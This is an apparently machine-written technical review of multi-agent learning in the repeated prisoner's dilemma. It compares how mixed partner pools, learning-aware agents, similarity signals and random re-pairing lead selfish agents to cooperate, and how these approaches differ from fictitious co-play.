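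But that behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the larger models cooperated with their copies only 36% to 52% of the time, while the 8B model's rate rose to 72%. When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step before each move in the original version, it defected against its copy almost every time. A pool of language-model partners could therefore contain conditional cooperators under one prompt and defectors under another with the same payoffs.

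## When does training against mixed partners produce cooperation?

Selfish agents that train only with each other usually learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues got such agents to cooperate by making half of their training partners simple fixed policies. Like the frozen partners in fictitious co-play (FCP), these policies never learn. Unlike in FCP, the other half of the partners were still learning, and the fixed policies were drawn at random instead of coming from self-play.

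### The mixed pool

The game lasts 100 rounds. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **D** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each fixed policy has five cooperation probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, as in the policies of Foerster and colleagues. The program draws each probability uniformly between 0 and 1. A learning agent plays half of its episodes with another learning agent and half with one of these random policies. It learns only from its own payoff and isn't told which kind of partner it has. Its recurrent network can remember the whole episode, so the agent can work out the kind of partner from the partner's moves.

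Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One was independent A2C, the policy gradient method that did poorly in much of Coopetition-Gym. The other was their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), which works in a cycle:

1. Train a network to predict the next action, observation and reward in recorded games.
2. Before each move, use the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q(a) of each action.
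3. Choose action a with a probability proportional to p(a) × exp(0.01 × Q(a)), where p(a) is the probability that the network predicts for the agent's own action.
4. Add the new games to the record and train the network again.

Each cycle changes behaviour only slightly. If cooperating looks 10 points better than defecting, the odds of cooperating rise by about 11%. The researchers first trained the network on 200,000 games between random fixed policies, then ran 30 cycles of 20,000 games each.

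With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The researchers ran the experiment with ten random seeds, then repeated it, changing one component at a time.

| Training partners | Does the agent know who its partner is? | Play between learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Half learners, half random fixed policies | No | Cooperation |
| Learners only | No | Defection |
| Half learners, half random fixed policies | Yes | Defection |

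In the last version, the agent received a fixed partner's full set of probabilities at the start of the episode, or a row of zeros if the partner was another learner.

The A2C results are better evidence than the PPI results that the fixed policies matter, because only the training pool changed for A2C. When the researchers removed the fixed policies from PPI's pool, they also replaced its initial training data with games of purely random moves. However, they searched for the A2C settings that worked best, so A2C may cooperate less reliably with other settings.

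### Why varied partners can lead to cooperation

Few of the fixed policies reward cooperation, so reward alone does not explain how training against them teaches an agent to cooperate. Suppose that in the long run a partner cooperates in a share *x* of rounds with an agent that always cooperates and a share *y* with one that always defects. The agent then earns 2*x* − 1 a round by always cooperating and 2*y* by always defecting, so cooperation is better only if *x* − *y* is more than 1/2. Only about 7% of policies drawn in this way meet that condition.

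Weis and colleagues propose a less direct explanation with three steps, and they tested each in a separate experiment.

Varied partners make an agent adapt during the episode, because no fixed behavior does well with every policy in the pool. The agent has to observe its partner and respond accordingly. The researchers trained a PPI agent only with random fixed policies. When they tested it with particular ones, it moved to the best response to each within a single episode.

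**An adaptive agent is open to extortion.** Extortion here means a policy that makes cooperation the partner's best response but keeps most of the gains. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, give a formula for such policies. In its simplest form for this game, the extorter always defects after its partner defects. After its partner cooperates, it cooperates with probability

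(χ + 2)/(2χ + 1),

where χ is the number of points the extorter earns for each point its partner earns. If χ is 1, the probability is 1 and the policy is tit-for-tat. If χ is 3, the probability is 5/7, or about 71%, and the long-run payoffs are as follows.

| How often the partner cooperates | Partner's payoff per round | Extorter's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.21 | 0.64 |
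| Always | 0.43 | 1.29 |

The partner earns the most by always cooperating, although it gets only a third as much as the extorter. An agent that adapts to maximize its own payoff will therefore learn to always cooperate.

To test this step, Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent from the first experiment and trained a new agent against it. The new PPI agent learned to take the larger share. It earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point each player gets from mutual cooperation. With A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25, but its behaviour was irregular, and the researchers suspect it had found a more complicated way to exploit its partner. The PPI result is therefore better evidence of extortion in the strict sense.

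**Two extorters push each other towards cooperation.** When two extorters with χ = 3 meet, each cooperates only 5/7 as often as the other, so cooperation soon dies out and both earn almost nothing. But each still rewards the other for cooperating. If one forgives 10% of defections, it cooperates in about 18% of rounds and its partner in 13%. The forgiving player earns 0.08 a round and the other 0.23, so both gain. If the other player also forgives 10%, both cooperate in 26% of rounds and earn 0.26. Each can keep gaining by forgiving more as long as its partner's reciprocity stays above Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold, which is 1/2 here.

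In the experiment, two PPI agents started with the extortion policies they had learned and trained against each other. They cooperated more as each episode went on and from one episode to the next. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection.

The full mixed pool showed a similar pattern. Early in training, learning agents tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and cooperated more as the episode continued. They mostly defected against fixed policies that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

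This account also explains why cooperation fails when agents can tell whether they face a learner or a fixed partner. An agent with this information can learn a separate policy for each. It then has no need to adapt in games with learners, so the other learner cannot extort it, and the two are in the same position as a pair trained only against each other.

In FCP's second stage, one agent learns to respond to frozen partners, much as in the first of the three experiments, and then training stops. Even if the finished agent adapts well, it has never played with another learner that could extort it or push it towards cooperation.

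### The earlier version with naive and learning-aware agents

Meulemans and colleagues had already found that a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents could cooperate, but their agents adapted between episodes instead of within them. A naive agent remembers only the current game and updates its policy after every batch of games. A learning-aware agent remembers a long series of games with the same partner, so it can see how the partner changes and influence what the partner learns.

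In the main experiment, a series consisted of 20 games of ten rounds each, and 16 series ran in parallel. After each game, a naive partner used all 16 results to update its policy. The group's four learning-aware agents met naive partners 75% of the time and one another the rest of the time, without knowing which kind of partner they had.

The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive partners and to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the naive agents, cooperation failed. An earlier experiment with five-number policies and exact calculations of expected payoffs gave the same result over 32 seeds. There, agents that initially cooperated only 1% of the time also escaped mutual defection. Agents benefited from rewarding a naive partner that occasionally cooperated, because the partner would then learn to cooperate more often.

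Cooperation depended on the learning rule as well as the mixed group. An agent's move in one of the 16 parallel games has only a small effect on the partner's next update, but that update affects all 16 of the games that follow. The researchers' learning rule accounts for this, while an older rule, M-FOS, gives the current game 16 times as much weight relative to later ones. When the researchers trained the same network in the same mixed group with M-FOS, all the agents learned to defect.

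The same researchers also examined LOLA, the learning-aware method of Foerster and colleagues. Agents that predicted only a few of their partner's learning steps cooperated. Agents that predicted 20 steps earned little with each other because each was trying to extort the other. Their low returns could be mistaken for a collapse to defection, but when one of them played a new naive learner, it extorted the learner into cooperating. The researchers improved the agents' returns with each other by adding the ordinary learning signal, which treats the partner as it is now.

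Finally, they trained agents in a two-player version of Clean-up, where each player can also "zap" the other, freezing it for five steps. After training in a mixed group, learning-aware agents playing with each other earned more, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less often than agents trained by the older rules. This is the most complex game in which either team found cooperation, though it has only two players and a small map that both can see in full.

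### How the pools differ from FCP's

Neither team included FCP in its experiments. The table compares the three training pools on the features most likely to matter.

| Feature | FCP | Weis and colleagues | Meulemans and colleagues | Was its effect tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners that are still learning | None | Half of episodes | All | Partly: a group made up only of learners defected, but neither team froze the learners in a mixed pool |
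| Conditional cooperators | Only if self-play produces them | A small share of the fixed policies, plus any learners that become reciprocal | Only agents that become reciprocal in training | No |
| Memory | The episode | The episode | Many games for learning-aware agents, one for naive agents | No |
| Partner's identity | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Yes, by Weis and colleagues: revealing it led to defection |
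| Source of variety | Different seeds and checkpoints | Randomly drawn strategies | Two kinds of learner | Partly: removing the variety led to defection, but neither team tried more seeds instead |

Partners that keep learning are not sufficient for cooperation, since both teams saw groups of learners defect, but they may be necessary. According to Weis and colleagues, a frozen partner can teach an agent to adapt or to extort, but the final move to cooperation requires both agents to keep learning. Nobody has tested this by freezing one agent at that point.

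It is also unclear whether cooperation depends on the few conditional cooperators among the random policies. Researchers could test this by removing only those policies. If agents still cooperated, that would support the idea that variety matters mainly because it makes agents adapt.

This explanation depends on memory, because an agent without it cannot adapt during an episode. But the five-number agents in the exact experiments of Meulemans and colleagues also cooperated, even though they remembered only the previous round. Their learning rule calculated how a partner would change, so they didn't have to remember the change. FCP's agents have memory but no such rule, so they are closer to the agents of Weis and colleagues.

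The learners-only version is closest to FCP's first stage, in which agents with memory train without outside partners. It ended in defection with both learning methods, which is a reason to expect many defectors in an FCP pool for this game. However, self-play between exact copies can turn out differently, as it did for the optimistic Q-learners that learned Pavlov.

More seeds would not necessarily provide the missing variety, because untrained networks all choose actions with roughly equal probability. Random five-number policies differ enough that an agent can learn to tell them apart, and it earns more reward if it treats them differently.

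### Cooperating with similar agents

Another approach works even in a single round. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that, before moving, each see a single number that noisily measures how different their two policies are.

In their simplest example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, then sees a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. It cooperates if that number is no larger than its own threshold.

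If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9. It then cooperates 80% of the time, but the 0.1 gap between their thresholds reduces player 2's cooperation to 90%. Player 1 gains 0.2 points from defecting more often and loses 0.3 because its partner cooperates less, so its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. Defection is no longer dominant, because a player can't change its own policy without changing what its partner sees.

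Agents rarely find this equilibrium by ordinary training, so the researchers added a pretraining stage. If V(π, ρ) is the payoff from playing policy π against policy ρ, each agent first learns to maximise

V(π, π) + V(π, ρ), where ρ is a randomly generated policy.

In a prisoner's dilemma, training an agent with both copies of itself and random policies teaches it to cooperate with the copies and defect against the random policies. FCP leaves out the training with copies. The training with random policies resembles practice with FCP's untrained partners.

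The researchers tested this in a more complex single-round game, where each action is a mathematical function and players cooperate by choosing a function close to a given target. Full cooperation gives each player a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gives each −5. After pretraining, two agents took turns learning a best response to each other.

| Training | Runs | Average payoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
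| With pretraining | 28 | −2.77 | Partial cooperation in 26 runs |
| Without pretraining | 26 | −5.26 | Generally mutual defection |

The 26 successful runs reached widely varying degrees of partial cooperation. In the least cooperative run, one player earned −4.85, hardly better than mutual defection. The agents cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they began responding to each other. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that an agent trained to recognise random policies may fail to recognise a skilled defector.

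This result is compatible with the finding that agents stop cooperating when they know who their partner is. A measure of similarity changes when the agent becomes less cooperative, whereas a label saying that the partner is a learner stays the same whatever the agent does. To use this method with FCP, a designer would have to give every partner a reliable measure of similarity and train the partners to respond to it.

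### Changing partners often

Agents that change partners often enough may also learn to cooperate without fixed policies, learning-aware agents or a special signal. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 selfish learners playing a long repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Each learner had a five-number policy and changed it slightly after every game to do better against the partner it had just played. Learners that kept the same partner ended up close to the mutual-defection payoff of 1. When the program shuffled the partners after every update, the average payoff dipped and then rose to 3, the full-cooperation payoff.

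In a simplified model of the same process, most learners first move towards constant defection, but a few remain close to tit-for-tat. Once defectors are common, these few gain by becoming more cooperative and forgiving. They also reward others for cooperating, and cooperation spreads. With fixed pairs, a defector whose partner also defects never meets a learner that would reward it for cooperating.

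Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, a draft dated 30 December 2025, extended this work to populations of 50 and to games whose state can change. They compared fixed and random pairings in four games:

- the repeated prisoner's dilemma;
- a version of Coins with two states, one for each colour of coin;
- a donation game in which a moderate gift produces more total value than a large one;
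- a prisoner's dilemma in which repeated mutual defection damages the environment and makes every payoff negative.

Random pairing produced higher average rewards than fixed pairing in all four games, whether agents calculated their gradients exactly or estimated them from sampled play. The results are averages over ten seeds. In the donation game, the agents settled on the moderate gift, so they had not simply learned to be as generous as possible. In the environmental game, even fixed pairs cooperated about two-thirds of the time, but randomly paired agents cooperated fully.

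Populations of ten were large enough to cooperate fairly consistently in the prisoner's dilemma. When Merrill and McAvoy used small neural networks, they first trained each one to copy a randomly drawn policy, so that different seeds would produce different behaviour. Networks that started with fairly extreme policies, with many probabilities near 0 or 1, reliably learned to cooperate, but those whose probabilities came from a uniform distribution often did not. Too much variety could also lower rewards. When policies were stored as tables of probabilities, the most extreme starting distribution did worst, possibly because an agent with probabilities very close to 0 or 1 gets little indication of how to improve.

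Merrill and McAvoy credit forgiving strategies with drawing defectors back to cooperation. Their evidence is a series of population snapshots in which extortion first becomes common and forgiving policies later spread. They did not remove the forgiving agents to see whether cooperation would fail.

Random partners do not always help. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin found that fixed pairs did better in a game where the players have to settle into different roles. They also note that if everyone starts out always defecting, switching partners will not change that. Wolfe and Plotkin's large population ended up defecting when everyone learned at the same speed, perhaps because the payoffs were different or because each learner responded to the whole population instead of one partner at a time.

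This kind of training is a form of population play, so it isn't evidence that a frozen pool would work. In an FCP pool, the few near-reciprocators could not become more forgiving as defectors became common. A designer could let FCP's first-stage agents train with one another before saving checkpoints, but the agents might then all learn the same conventions.

### From small games to larger ones

Weis and colleagues describe their approach as "a scalable path toward cooperative multi-agent systems", but they tested it only in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with two players, two actions and networks of 128 memory units. The game has a fixed ending, but the researchers treat it as open-ended because their small networks don't count the rounds and exploit that ending. Larger networks could make cooperation harder if they learned to do this.

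The pool would also be hard to reproduce in a richer game. Five numbers describe every policy in the prisoner's dilemma that depends only on the previous round, so a program can easily draw varied and responsive partners. The ways to harvest apples in Commons Harvest have no equally short description. Random network weights would mostly produce players that wander, and hand-written partners would be limited to strategies the designer thought of. A language model could write the partners, as in PopGen, but so far researchers have tested such partners only in games with a shared reward.

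Partners that learn create another difficulty in larger games, because they may take a long time to acquire basic skills. Meulemans and colleagues had to start the naive agents in their version of Clean-up as copies of the learning-aware ones, because naive agents would have learned too slowly from scratch. The partners' initial policies therefore differed less than in the prisoner's dilemma.

The failures of Melting Pot's selfish agents suggest that training in a group is not enough to produce cooperation. Those agents did not train against a pool of strategies chosen for variety, and their networks started from random weights rather than deliberately different behaviour. Their failures therefore do not contradict the results from small games, but they make it risky to assume that agents will learn the same way in large ones.
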